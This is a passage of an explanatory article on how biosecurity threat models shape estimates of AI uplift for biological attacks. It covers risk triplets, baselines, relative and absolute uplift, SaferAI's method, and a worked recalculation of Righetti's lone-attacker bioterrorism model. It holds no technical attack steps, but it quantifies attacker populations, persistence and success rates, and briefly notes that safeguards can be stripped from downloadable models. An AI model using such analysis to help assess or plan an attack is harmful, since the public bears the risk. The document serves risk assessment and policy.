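# How biosecurity threat models shape estimates of AI uplift for biological attacks

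## What is a biosecurity threat model, and what does "uplift" mean?

A biosecurity threat model is an explicit set of assumptions about who might attempt a biological attack, by what route, how often and with what result. Biosecurity concerns the deliberate or unauthorized creation, acquisition or release of harmful biological agents. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, distinguishes it from biosafety, which concerns accidents in legitimate research. Analysts use threat models to estimate how likely an attack is, how much harm it would do and, more recently, how much AI systems change that likelihood or harm.

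*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a US National Academies report, notes that natural outbreaks happen all the time but deliberate releases have been rare. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article on the news site Transformer, gives a likely reason: the people who want to mount an attack seldom have the expertise and resources to carry one out. Because there are too few past attacks to estimate the risk of AI-assisted ones directly, an estimate has to come from a chain of separate assumptions. Two careful analysts can reach very different estimates for the same AI system just because one assumed a lone amateur and the other an organised group.

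### Risk as a list of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed treating risk as a "set of triplets". Each triplet $(s_i, p_i, c_i)$ consists of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook, multiplies a single scenario's probability by its consequence to get an expected loss per year. For example, a hypothetical scenario with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of 500 deaths contributes 0.5 expected deaths a year, and so does one with a one-in-ten yearly chance of 5 deaths. Expected loss doesn't distinguish the rarer, deadlier scenario from the other, which is a good reason to keep the list of triplets as well as the total.

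*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) applies this definition to biological attacks by pairing each scenario with one that differs only in the attacker's use of AI. The AI scenario has its own probability and consequence, written $(s_i^{AI}, p_i^{AI}, c_i^{AI})$. AI raises the risk from a scenario if it raises the probability or the consequence without lowering the other enough to offset the increase. For example, doubling the probability and halving the consequence would leave the expected harm unchanged.

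The pairing assumes that each AI scenario has a counterpart without AI, which seems fair for now. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* divides an attack into six steps, from forming the intent to releasing the agent. It uses the same six steps with and without AI, reasoning that AI tools could not yet reliably replace a step. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) takes a compatible view. It reports that there had been no credible claims of AI models suggesting previously unknown pathways, and concludes that AI matters mainly by making steps on existing pathways easier. A risk chain is a sequence of stages that must all succeed before an attack causes harm.

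Filling in the numbers is harder than drawing up the lists, partly because probability and consequence are not independent. A change of plan that would make an attack worse may also make it harder to complete, and a more severe outbreak may draw a stronger public-health response. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* therefore holds the consequence fixed and compares one step at a time. It considers whether an actor with a fixed amount of time would succeed at the step with a search engine alone, and whether the same actor would succeed with a search engine and a chatbot. The chatbot's effect depends on how often the actor would succeed only with it and how often only without it, and no data on those frequencies existed in 2024. The paper accepts that chatbots probably raise the chance of success at steps that depend on findable information, but a risk manager cannot judge whether the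 increase matters without knowing its size.

### The elements of a threat model

A usable scenario specifies an actor, a class of agent, a route, a target and an outcome. The actor may be anyone from a novice (someone without specialist training in biology) to a state programme. The class of agent may be known or novel. The route is how the actor gets from intention to release, and the target is who or what the attack is meant to harm. The outcome needs a cut-off, because a model that counts every event will produce a far higher frequency than one that counts only catastrophes. California's SB-53, a law on frontier AI, sets one at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

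Authors group these elements differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) combines actor, target and "vector", which covers both the agent and the method. It fixes the target as a civilian population, so its scenarios differ only in actor and vector. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses environment, threat source and capability instead. The National Academies start from their own 2018 framework, which has four factors: how usable the technology is, how usable the result would be as a weapon, what the work demands of the actor, and how far defenders could mitigate the harm. The last factor is easy to leave out, but a threat model without it accounts for attackers' use of AI and not for its use by defenders, such as vaccine developers and disease-surveillance teams.

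The choice of scenario also determines what an experiment should measure. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory and called uplift "not well defined" on its own. Specifying an actor let them define a measure. For a low-skill individual with few resources, it might be whether a participant completes a harmless laboratory task in a given time with limited equipment. For an actor with another aim, it might be the quantity of a harmless stand-in product. By the same reasoning, a trial that gives participants costly equipment is poor evidence about someone who could never obtain it.

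### Baseline, relative uplift and absolute uplift

Uplift is the gain in an attacker's capability, or in risk, that comes from an AI system, and every gain needs a starting point. The baseline is the risk or success rate without the AI system under assessment, but with the other tools people already have. Relative uplift is the value with AI divided by the baseline value. Absolute uplift is the value with AI minus the baseline value. Two invented groups show why an analyst needs both:

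| | Baseline success | Success with AI | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1% | 3% | 3 times | 2 percentage points | 20 |
| Group B | 20% | 40% | 2 times | 20 percentage points | 200 |

Group A gains more by the relative measure, but group B gains ten times as much by the absolute one. Both rankings are valid. The ratio shows how many times as likely a person is to succeed with the system as without it, while the difference, multiplied by the number of attempts, gives the number of extra successes. Group A can therefore have more extra successes if it makes enough attempts: with 10,000 attempts in group A for every 100 in group B, AI would add 200 successes in group A and 20 in group B.

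Relative uplift can also mislead when the baseline success rate is very low or high. A rise from 0.01% to 1% is a hundredfold relative uplift but still leaves 99 failures in every 100 attempts. A group that already succeeds 60% of the time can never reach a relative uplift of 2, because that would require a 120% success rate. Chan and colleagues make a related point about states and similarly equipped groups, which may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high baseline, although even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms.

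Analysts do not agree on the baseline either. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses attackers who make negligible or no use of AI. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI defines its "High" biological threshold relative to unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Experiments usually compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such evaluations, warns that this comparison is getting less clean as search engines build AI into their results. If the aim is to compare AI with no AI, a comparison group that accidentally gets some AI help will tend to make the measured uplift too small.

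The choice of baseline can greatly change an uplift estimate. Suppose that 40% of a group succeed at a task with a new AI model. The relative uplift is 4 if 10% would have succeeded with the tools of 2021, 2 if 20% would have succeeded with an ordinary internet search, and about 1.1 if 35% would have succeeded with AI models already on the market. The last comparison measures marginal risk, which is the risk that one more model adds when comparable models are already available. All three figures are correct for the same model, so a reader can't interpret any of them without knowing the baseline.

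### Uplift in skill and uplift in risk

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses of the word "uplift". RAND, a research organisation, has applied it to any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors. OpenAI has rarely used the term, and then to mean a change in performance from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. The word also implies that AI helps the user, while the neutral term "treatment effect" also covers AI that makes no difference or hinders the user.

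One person can know how to do a task without being able to do it. Romero-Severson and colleagues distinguish knowledge-based uplift, which shows up in written plans and answers, from "real uplift", the practical ability to carry out a complex technical task. They think a lack of skill is often the main barrier for an untrained person in biology.

A gain in practical skill is still not a gain in risk to society. Anterola and colleagues write the expected harm from one kind of attack as $N \times P \times h$: the number of attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between the products with and without it, summed over all kinds of attack:

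$$\Delta E[H] = \sum_j \left( N_j^{AI} P_j^{AI} h_j^{AI} - N_j P_j h_j \right)$$

Skill mostly affects $P$, but AI could also persuade more people that an attempt is worth making, let the same people try more often, or change the harm from each success. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists four places where uplift can act: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success at each step, and the size of the harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which deals with hacking, names some of these effects separately: "efficacy uplift" for success rates, "volume uplift" for the number of attacks, and "target uplift" for the ability to reach larger or better-defended victims.

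A gain in skill can differ greatly from the resulting change in risk. If AI raises success at one stage of a risk chain from 20% to 40%, and all the other stages together succeed 1% of the time, success over the whole chain rises from 0.2% to 0.4%. That is still a doubling, but the absolute increase is 0.2 percentage points rather than 20. If AI also increased the number of attempts by half, expected harm would triple, though no test of individual skill would detect the extra attempts. If the people who gained the skill had no wish to attack anyone, expected harm would not change. Even the doubling assumes that people who pass one stage only with AI's help do as well at later stages as those who would have passed it unaided, and they may well not.

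For biology, $N$ and $h$ are mostly guesswork. Anterola and colleagues consider the evidence too thin for a numerical safety floor, so they give no illustrative values for either and develop only the structure of $P$. Others state their guesses explicitly, including the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation whose model estimates the deaths that would result from a gain in skill.

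### Language models and AI tools built for biology

"AI" here means two kinds of system. General-purpose language models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, answer questions in ordinary language, explain and summarise sources, and help with planning and troubleshooting. Biological tools, which are trained on data such as protein structures or DNA sequences, predict or design molecules. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, is the best known of these tools.

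*Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports two dynamics that experts described at a June 2025 roundtable. Language models may spread existing knowledge to many more people, which the report calls diffusion. Biological design tools may increase what already capable people can do, which it calls amplification. In a threat model, diffusion mainly affects how many actors there are and how well the weaker ones do, while amplification affects what the strongest actors can do and how much harm a successful attack could cause. An estimate of how much a chatbot helps a novice is therefore very weak evidence of how much a design tool helps an expert.

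The tools also differ in how much expertise they require. Transformer's reporter, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's public database and struggled to make sense of the results. This obstacle is shrinking because AI agents (language models that can operate other software) can increasingly run specialised tools for a user and explain the output. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes the contribution of language models alone as debated, and the risks from combining them with specialised tools as clearer. A threat model that covers each kind of system separately can miss these combined risks.

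### The National Academies' ΔAI and the if-then approach

The National Academies' 2025 report focuses on AI-enabled biological tools and excludes general-purpose chatbots. Its central term is "capability uplift", written ΔAI, meaning the ways in which these tools can uniquely enable biosecurity risks. The delta, the mathematical symbol for change, refers to what AI adds to a concern that existed before it.

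The committee looked for uplift along the cycle biologists use to engineer living systems: design, build, test, learn. It found the most uplift in forming ideas and designing. Turning a digital design into a physical product remained a bottleneck, which AI did not necessarily ease. Uplift also depended on the complexity of what was being designed. Tools available at the time could design single biomolecules, but they could model only some narrow features of existing pathogens and could not design a virus from scratch. Chan and colleagues report that researchers have since used genome models to generate working genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, although no published study has shown AI designing a novel human pathogen with end-to-end laboratory validation.

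ΔAI describes capability, which the committee distinguished from intent. The committee used no classified information and did not present its report as a threat assessment. In the notation above, the report covers parts of $P$ and $h$ but not $N$.

Because capabilities change faster than reports, the committee recommended an "if-then" strategy instead of forecasts. If a particular kind of dataset becomes available, evaluators should watch for the capability it could support. If that capability appears, they should watch for specific outputs and assess the risk. The strategy starts with data because biological models cannot learn what nobody has measured, so a new dataset can be an earlier warning sign than a new model. The evaluations should also use realistic threat models, based on the four factors of the 2018 framework.

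*From capability uplift to capability governance* (Luhachack, Connell and Berger, 2026) extends the idea to AI agents. If an agent can turn a broad biological goal into a multi-step workflow, evaluators should find out whether it only suggests steps or can also order materials and control instruments. If it can take such actions, its operators should require human approval and keep tamper-evident logs. This kind of monitoring doesn't require an estimate of how many people want to attack, but it also can't turn a warning into a probability. Luhachack and colleagues acknowledge that their examples do not establish validated thresholds.

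## How does a gain in skill become an estimate of deaths?

To turn a gain in skill into an estimate of deaths, an analyst has to estimate each term in $N \times P \times h$, where $N$ is the number of attempts per year, $P$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ is the harm from each success. If there are 2 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and each success kills 50,000 people, the expected harm is 100 deaths a year, although most centuries would have no deaths from these attacks.

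An AI system that doubled either the success rate or the number of attempts would add 100 expected deaths a year, while one that doubled both would add 300. A trial of skill helps estimate only the success rate, so the analyst has to get the other numbers from historical data or judgement.

The estimate also depends on how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the AI-assisted harm by an exposure factor. This factor is 1 for public access over the internet and below 1 for access restricted to approved users. It can exceed 1 for a model that anyone can download, since users can copy it, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

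### Success as a product of stages

Few people could give a sensible estimate of $P$ for a whole attack, so analysts break it into the stages of the risk chain. Anterola and colleagues write it as

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_K$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of getting through stage $k$ for an attacker who has got through all the earlier ones. Five stages with a 50% chance each give an overall chance of about 3%. If AI removed one of these obstacles completely, the overall chance would double to about 6%. If it only raised every stage from 50% to 60%, the overall chance would reach about 8%. A little help everywhere can therefore matter more than a lot of help in one place, and an experiment on a single stage would miss most of it.

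The formula holds whether or not the stages are independent, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier successes. It is easy to use population averages instead, which usually underestimates success when the same skill helps at every stage. If half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of two stages 90% of the time, while the other half pass each stage 10% of the time, the average success rate at each stage is 50%. Multiplying the two averages gives 25%, but the true figure is 41%, because most of the attackers who reach the second stage are skilled.

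Some stages can also be completed in more than one way. If an attacker can try two independent routes with success rates of 10% and 20%, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8$, or 28%. If choosing one route rules out the other, the chance is at most 20%. A modeller who is wrong about whether the attacker can try both will get the wrong answer, even with perfect data on each route.

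### The six-step method

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out a procedure for filling in these numbers. SaferAI, a research organisation, designed it for several kinds of AI risk, including biological weapons, but has tested it in depth only on hacking.

The modeller starts by choosing scenarios, each combining an actor, a target and a method. For hacking, SaferAI began with 560 combinations and cut them down to a few based on historical precedent, plausibility and how AI was likely to help.

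The next step is to model each scenario using four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each one makes per year, the stages of the attack with their probabilities, and the damage from a successful attack. Separating actors from attempts is useful because AI could attract new attackers without making existing ones faster, or the reverse. Deciding how finely to divide the stages is harder. Narrow stages are easier to estimate and to match with tests, but experts estimating a narrow stage may each have a different attack in mind, and their combined estimates may then not describe any attack that could happen.

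The third step is to estimate the baseline from historical rates, case studies and expert review. SaferAI tested its review process by secretly altering 3 of the 12 probabilities in a hacking scenario, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring, although there was only one reviewer and SaferAI had warned him that the scenario might contain false values. He also didn't recover the original numbers exactly, suggesting 60% where SaferAI had changed 50% to 85%.

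The modeller then picks indicators of AI capability. SaferAI uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It regards uplift trials as more comprehensive, but they are expensive and each one tests a model that soon becomes obsolete.

In the fifth step, experts translate benchmark results into the factors of the risk model. They imagine an AI model that can reliably solve a given task but nothing harder, and estimate what the success rate or number of attempts would be if attackers had it. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value and a level of confidence, then discusses the answers with the others and revises them. One scenario can take the experts up to a month of part-time work, so SaferAI has also experimented with using language models in their place. This is arguably the weakest step, because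 a benchmark score has no fixed relationship to the number of attacks. The estimate of risk can therefore be no better than the experts' opinion of what the score implies.

The last step combines the uncertain factors by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, calculates the resulting risk, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is. Each repetition uses values from only one expert, so the simulation doesn't pair one expert's optimism about one factor with another's pessimism about the next.

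SaferAI acknowledges two simplifications in its method that could matter a lot for biology. The method does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although better odds might well lead more people to try. It also probably underestimates risk when rare, extreme events cause much of the harm, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average outcome rather than the full spread of outcomes.

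### A model of attacks by individuals and very small groups

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents a model of this general kind for biology. It starts from hypothetical trial results instead of a benchmark score. In one trial, AI raises the share of STEM graduates (people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics) who can make a known virus in a laboratory from 1% to 11%. In another, AI helps such graduates produce attack plans that an expert panel rates as satisfactory. The model estimates what would follow if both results came in and nobody added further safeguards, not whether any AI system can do these things.

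The attackers are "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five who are not acting for a state or a terrorist organisation. The outcome threshold is an epidemic that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. For each of three population groups, the model multiplies six parameters, and it then adds up the groups:

$$\text{expected deaths per year} = \sum_{g} A_g \times L_g \times O_g \times R_g \times E \times D$$

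$A \times R$ corresponds to the number of attempts in the general formula, $L \times O \times E$ to the probability of success, and $D$ to the harm. The table gives the central values from the report's summary, with arrows showing which values change in the AI scenario. The last column gives Righetti's own rating of the evidence.

| Parameter | Laboratory biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else | Evidence |
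|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with the means to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | High |
| L: share who would succeed in the laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% | Low |
| O: share of those who would overcome real-world obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% | Medium |
| R: people per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 | Low |
| E: chance that a release causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Low |
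| D: deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | High |

The trial result directly changes only one cell of this table, the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates. The other changes are Righetti's judgements about side effects. He assumes that an AI system this capable would also help PhDs and people without degrees in the sciences, and that better odds would persuade twice as many people outside the PhD group to try. He leaves O unchanged because he assumes that two effects roughly cancel out. AI would help with planning, but the people who get through the laboratory stage only because of AI would be less able, on average, than those who could have done it unaided.

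### Where the inputs come from

The number of people is the most reliable input. Righetti counted US graduates by year, discounted older cohorts whose training may be out of date, kept the share who could afford the equipment, and scaled the result up to a global figure.

Laboratory success is much harder to estimate, partly because it depends on how long someone keeps trying. From terrorism case studies and a forecasting survey, he concluded that about half of would-be attackers give up with each doubling of the time required. Of those who put in one month, about 32% would last three months and 8% would last a year. He also checked this against the plentiful data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. To raise novices' average success rate by much, AI would therefore have to help people who would otherwise quit after three to six months.

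When he wrote the report, Righetti knew of no public experiment on how well non-experts perform in a laboratory. The only explicit published estimate he found was a 0–5% chance of success for novices and 55–75% for highly skilled individuals. His survey of 46 subject experts and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate prediction) implied about 1% for STEM graduates and 11% for PhDs. Some of the experts he interviewed thought that even a PhD would struggle outside their own field, while others thought that most novices could succeed. He chose 20% for PhDs as a compromise between sources that differ by a factor of six.

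For real-world obstacles, such as avoiding detection, Righetti used reference classes, which are sets of past events that resemble the one in question. In a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 45% succeeded, but only 26% of the attempts by individuals did. He used other comparisons as bounds. Two of 32 post-war plots against US presidents injured their target, and 18 of 23 major heists succeeded. These rates range from 6% to 78%, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of reference class. He then adjusted his figure for novices upwards, because someone who has succeeded at difficult laboratory work is probably unusually capable in general. This is the same problem as in the two-stage example above, and he handled it by judgement instead of modelling the correlation.

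The share of people who would attempt an attack is the least certain input. Records of past plots suggest about 0.01 attempts per million STEM graduates per year, and a comparison with presidential assassination attempts suggests about 0.1 per million people. The survey implied much higher rates, between 1 and 100 per million for PhDs. Righetti suspected that some respondents had misread the question, so he treated the survey as an upper bound and chose 0.3 per million. He may be right, but trusting the survey more would give a far higher baseline.

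If his rates applied to whole populations and not just to their capable members, they would imply two or three serious attempts a year worldwide, nearly all of them failures. An intelligence agency might be able to check a claim like that.

The 20% chance of an epidemic comes from multiplying three rough judgements (40%, 50% and 80%), which gives 16% before rounding. Righetti based the estimate largely on private conversations and withheld some of the reasoning as too sensitive to publish, so outsiders can't examine it properly. The figure for deaths comes from the history of natural epidemics.

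### The central result

Righetti gave most parameters a range as well as a central value and ran 100,000 simulations. The results were:

| | Without AI (90% interval) | AI scenario (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out the attack | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

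An annual chance of 0.15% means about one epidemic every 670 years, and 1.0% means one every century. The extra 12,000 expected deaths a year are therefore an average over long stretches with no deaths and rare disasters. Using a standard US government value for a life saved, Righetti puts the cost of these extra deaths at roughly $100 billion a year. The number of capable people rises about elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups he considers less likely to attack.

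Much of the uncertainty about the chance of an epidemic is common to both columns, so the overlap between their 90% intervals does not imply that AI might make no difference. If a release is more likely to cause an epidemic than Righetti thinks, it is more likely both with and without AI, and the ratio between the columns stays the same. The sevenfold relative uplift does not depend on E, but the absolute uplift, which determines how many people die, depends on every parameter.

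GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives Righetti's own estimate as an increase from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report's web summary instead gives an increase from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Those percentages match the median answers of the 11 reviewers he surveyed.

### Redoing the calculation

The model is simple enough to check by hand. Without AI, the summary values put the annual chance of a capable attack by a PhD at $150{,}000 \times 0.20 \times 0.67 \times 0.3/1{,}000{,}000$, or about 0.6%. The same calculation gives 0.2% for STEM graduates and 0.07% for everyone else. These add up to about 0.87%. Multiplying by the 20% chance that such an attack causes an epidemic gives a 0.17% annual chance of an epidemic. With the AI values, that chance is 1.4%.

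The summary tables, however, label row O as the share who would be "caught or stopped". Read literally, this means that only 33% of capable PhDs and 67% of the others would get through. The baseline would still be 0.17%, because the lower figure for PhDs happens to offset the higher figures for the other groups, but the AI scenario would come to 2.4%.

The label is wrong. In the section on this parameter, Righetti defines it as the share who would *overcome* the obstacles, and the table there calls it a success rate. The head counts fit this definition, since 22,000 of the 33,000 PhDs who could succeed in the laboratory, or two-thirds, remain after the real-world obstacles. Read correctly, the summary table therefore gives 1.4%.

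The report is also inconsistent about the value of O for the two groups without PhDs. The executive summary has 33%, the tables in the body have 26%, and the accompanying text describes an upward adjustment to 50%. The results, with 67% for PhDs except in the row that follows the mistaken label, are:

| Success rate O for non-PhDs | Without AI | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 26% (tables in the body) | 0.16% | 1.1% |
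| 33% (executive summary) | 0.17% | 1.4% |
| 50% (text in the body) | 0.20% | 2.0% |
| 67%, with 33% for PhDs (summary as labelled) | 0.17% | 2.4% |

All of these results for the AI scenario are well inside the 90% interval of 0.15% to 13%, so the inconsistencies do not undermine the general finding, but they do show that the second digit of any of these numbers means very little.

A more interesting use of the arithmetic is to introduce the AI scenario's changes one at a time, using the executive summary's values:

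| Cumulative change | Chance of an epidemic per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.17% |
| Laboratory success of STEM graduates rises from 1% to 11% | 0.57% |
| Laboratory success of the other two groups also rises | 0.81% |
| Twice as many people outside the PhD group try | 1.4% |

The hypothetical trial result accounts for only a third of the increase. Nearly half comes from the assumption that more people would try, which a trial of skill can't test. These shares depend on the order in which the steps are applied. If nobody's skill had changed, doubling the number of people who try would add only about 0.05 percentage points. For someone who accepts the trial result but doubts that AI would motivate anyone new, the estimate is 0.8%, or about 0.6% if they also doubt the wider gains in skill.

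Righetti found the same kind of interaction when he varied the inputs for STEM graduates. When he raised only their laboratory success, to 10%, median expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When he raised only the share who would try, to 1 per million, median expected deaths stayed below 33,000. Raising both brought the figure above 100,000.

### Why the simulation gives different numbers

The hand calculation gives 0.17% and 1.4%, while the simulation gives 0.15% and about 1.0%. Different values of O explain part of the gap, but the two methods would produce different results even with identical inputs.

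Righetti mostly used lognormal distributions, with beta distributions for percentages. Both are skewed, with a long tail of high values that pulls the mean above the median. The central values in his tables are often higher than the medians implied by his ranges. For example, he puts laboratory success for STEM graduates without AI at 1%, with a 90% interval of 0.1% to 4%, but a lognormal distribution with that interval has a median of about 0.6%. Multiplying several slightly high central values gives a noticeably higher result than the simulated median.

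Adding up the three groups has the opposite effect. If each group contributes 1 unit of risk with 60% probability and 10 units with 40% probability, each group's median is 1 and the medians add up to 3. But there is only a 22% chance that all three contribute 1 unit, and the median of the total is 12. Similarly, in the real model, the central estimates for the yearly chance of an attack by each group are 0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05%, which add up to 0.5%, but simulating all three together gives about 1%. In the baseline, the two effects happen to cancel almost completely.

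Multiplying a 0.15% annual chance by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 deaths a year, nearly twice the reported 2,000. The 2.5 million is roughly the mean of a lopsided range from 100,000 to 10 million, whereas the 2,000 is the median of the simulated results.

The headline figures are medians, but an expected value is strictly a mean. If the simulated results were exactly lognormal, with the medians and 90% intervals that Righetti reports, the means would be about four times the medians, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year without AI and 58,000 in the AI scenario. A cost-benefit analysis would normally use the mean, so the increase it should weigh may be closer to 50,000 deaths a year than to 12,000. But most of the gap between those two figures comes from the simulated outcomes with the most deaths, where the evidence is weakest.

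The simulation also leaves out some of the uncertainty. It reflects only the ranges Righetti put in, and he did not model correlations between the parameters. If the people most willing to attack were also the most capable, the true risk would be higher than the simulated estimate.

### What the model leaves out

Righetti chose a narrow scenario so he could study it in depth. The model leaves out states, terrorist organisations and any group of more than five people. It also excludes agents that do not spread from person to person, attacks on crops, theft, accidental release and threats to use a weapon. An attack that killed 9,000 people would not count. The separate estimate for a scenario in which AI also helps discover new viruses is about 52,000 deaths a year.

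He focused on individuals because they are among the least able attackers today, so AI has the most room to make a difference. The model is therefore little help in judging whether AI could make the strongest programmes more dangerous. He suggests reading the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems that reach these thresholds. This is reasonable in that the excluded scenarios can only add to the total. But for the scenario the model does cover, 14,000 could just as easily be too high as too low.

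## How much does the estimate depend on who the attacker is?

In Righetti's model, AI raises the annual chance of an epidemic about sevenfold. That average combines a twofold rise for PhD biologists with rises of about twentyfold for STEM graduates and for everyone else.

The table below gives the annual chance of a capable attempt, meaning one by someone who could both do the laboratory work and overcome the real-world obstacles. It uses the central values from the executive summary, so the total rises eightfold rather than the sevenfold rise in the simulation.

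| Population | Without AI | AI scenario | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift (percentage points) | Relative uplift if AI persuades nobody new to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 0.60% | 1.2% | 2 times | 0.6 | 2 times |
| STEM graduates | 0.20% | 4.4% | 22 times | 4.2 | 11 times |
| Everyone else | 0.07% | 1.3% | 20 times | 1.3 | 10 times |
| All | 0.87% | 6.9% | 8 times | 6.0 | 5 times |

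The size of each group and the share who would overcome real-world obstacles are the same with and without AI, so they cancel out of each group's ratio. The ratio for everyone else is less certain than the others, because Righetti gives that group's baseline rate of laboratory success as 0.1% in the summary but 0.05% in the body of the report. With the lower rate, the group's relative uplift would be 40.

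Without AI, PhDs account for about 70% of the chance of a capable attempt in the model, even though STEM graduates outnumber them by more than 100 to 1. This is because an average PhD is about 400 times as likely as an average STEM graduate to make a capable attempt in a given year. In the AI scenario, that ratio falls to about 37, which is too low to offset the difference in numbers, and the PhDs' share drops to 18%. So the model implies that AI would lead to more attackers, most of them without PhDs.

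Any of these groups can look like the main worry, depending on the measure. AI raises the laboratory success rate of PhDs by 20 percentage points, that of STEM graduates by 10 and that of everyone else by 0.9. PhDs gain the most in percentage points, but they have the smallest relative uplift and add the least to the yearly risk.

Righetti points out that attackers can also be sorted by persistence rather than education. In his forecasting survey, the median respondent gave a STEM graduate a 0.8% chance of laboratory success after three months of effort, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. Few STEM graduates would keep going for a year, but those who did would account for 63% of the group's successes without AI. A model that sorted people by persistence would probably show a modest relative uplift for the few who persist and a large one for the many who give up early.

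### Motive as a parameter

The last column of the table drops Righetti's assumption that AI would double the share of people outside the PhD group who try. Without that assumption, the increases fall from 22 and 20 times to 11 and 10 times, which is the effect of skill alone.

He assumes this because he expects people who know AI has improved their odds to be more willing to try. Someone who expects a year of work for a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months of work for a 20% chance. This is plausible, but willingness depends on what people believe about their chances, and a trial measures their actual chances. Exaggerated news coverage could increase the number of attempts even if AI gave no practical help, and an AI system that did help might not increase the number if would-be attackers didn't realise it could help them.

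The same reasoning could apply to PhDs, whose laboratory success rate doubles in the AI scenario. If the number of PhDs who try also doubled, their relative uplift would be 4, and the total chance of a capable attempt would be 8.1% a year.

The baseline rates already link motive to skill. Righetti assumes that PhDs are 10 times as likely to try as STEM graduates and 30 times as likely as everyone else, partly because they are more aware of the option and partly because they have better odds. His 90% interval for PhDs runs from 0.03 to 3 attempts per million people per year. Changing this one number within that interval, and nothing else, has a large effect:

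| PhDs who would try, per million per year | Capable attempts without AI | AI scenario | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.3% | 5.8% | 18 times | 5.5 |
| 0.3 (central value) | 0.9% | 6.9% | 8 times | 6.0 |
| 3 | 6.3% | 17.7% | 3 times | 11.4 |

If trained biologists attack more often, relative uplift falls, because more of the risk comes from people whose chance of success AI only doubles. Absolute uplift rises, because doubling a larger baseline risk adds more risk. Two analysts who agree on how AI affects people's skills but disagree on who attacks could report relative uplifts of 18 and 3.

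A Transformer article gives a reason to think that the rate for PhDs is low. US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. The article also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who worries that AI will give intelligence to "malicious (but otherwise average) people". Both points can be true. If few people have both the skill and the wish to kill, the rarity of attacks by biologists is weak evidence about what people without their training would do if they could.

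Nearly all the experts Righetti interviewed thought the motive was exceptionally rare, although several thought an attempt could plausibly happen once in a generation. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, which they can get through simpler violence, and an infectious agent could kill the people they claim to be fighting for. But a few ideologies favour mass death, and a lone attacker has fewer allies to worry about. These considerations are hard to turn into a rate per million.

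Public records can't establish how many attacks people plan either, since they can miss plots that the police stop quietly or the plotters abandon. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving one toxin in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists told him the true rate of intended attacks was above 10 a year, more than 30 times as high. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence about malicious actors is confidential, so an intelligence agency may have a much better estimate than any published one.

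Even a complete record might be a poor guide to the future, because terrorism comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 to more than 15 a year during the 2010s.

### Organised groups, states and insiders

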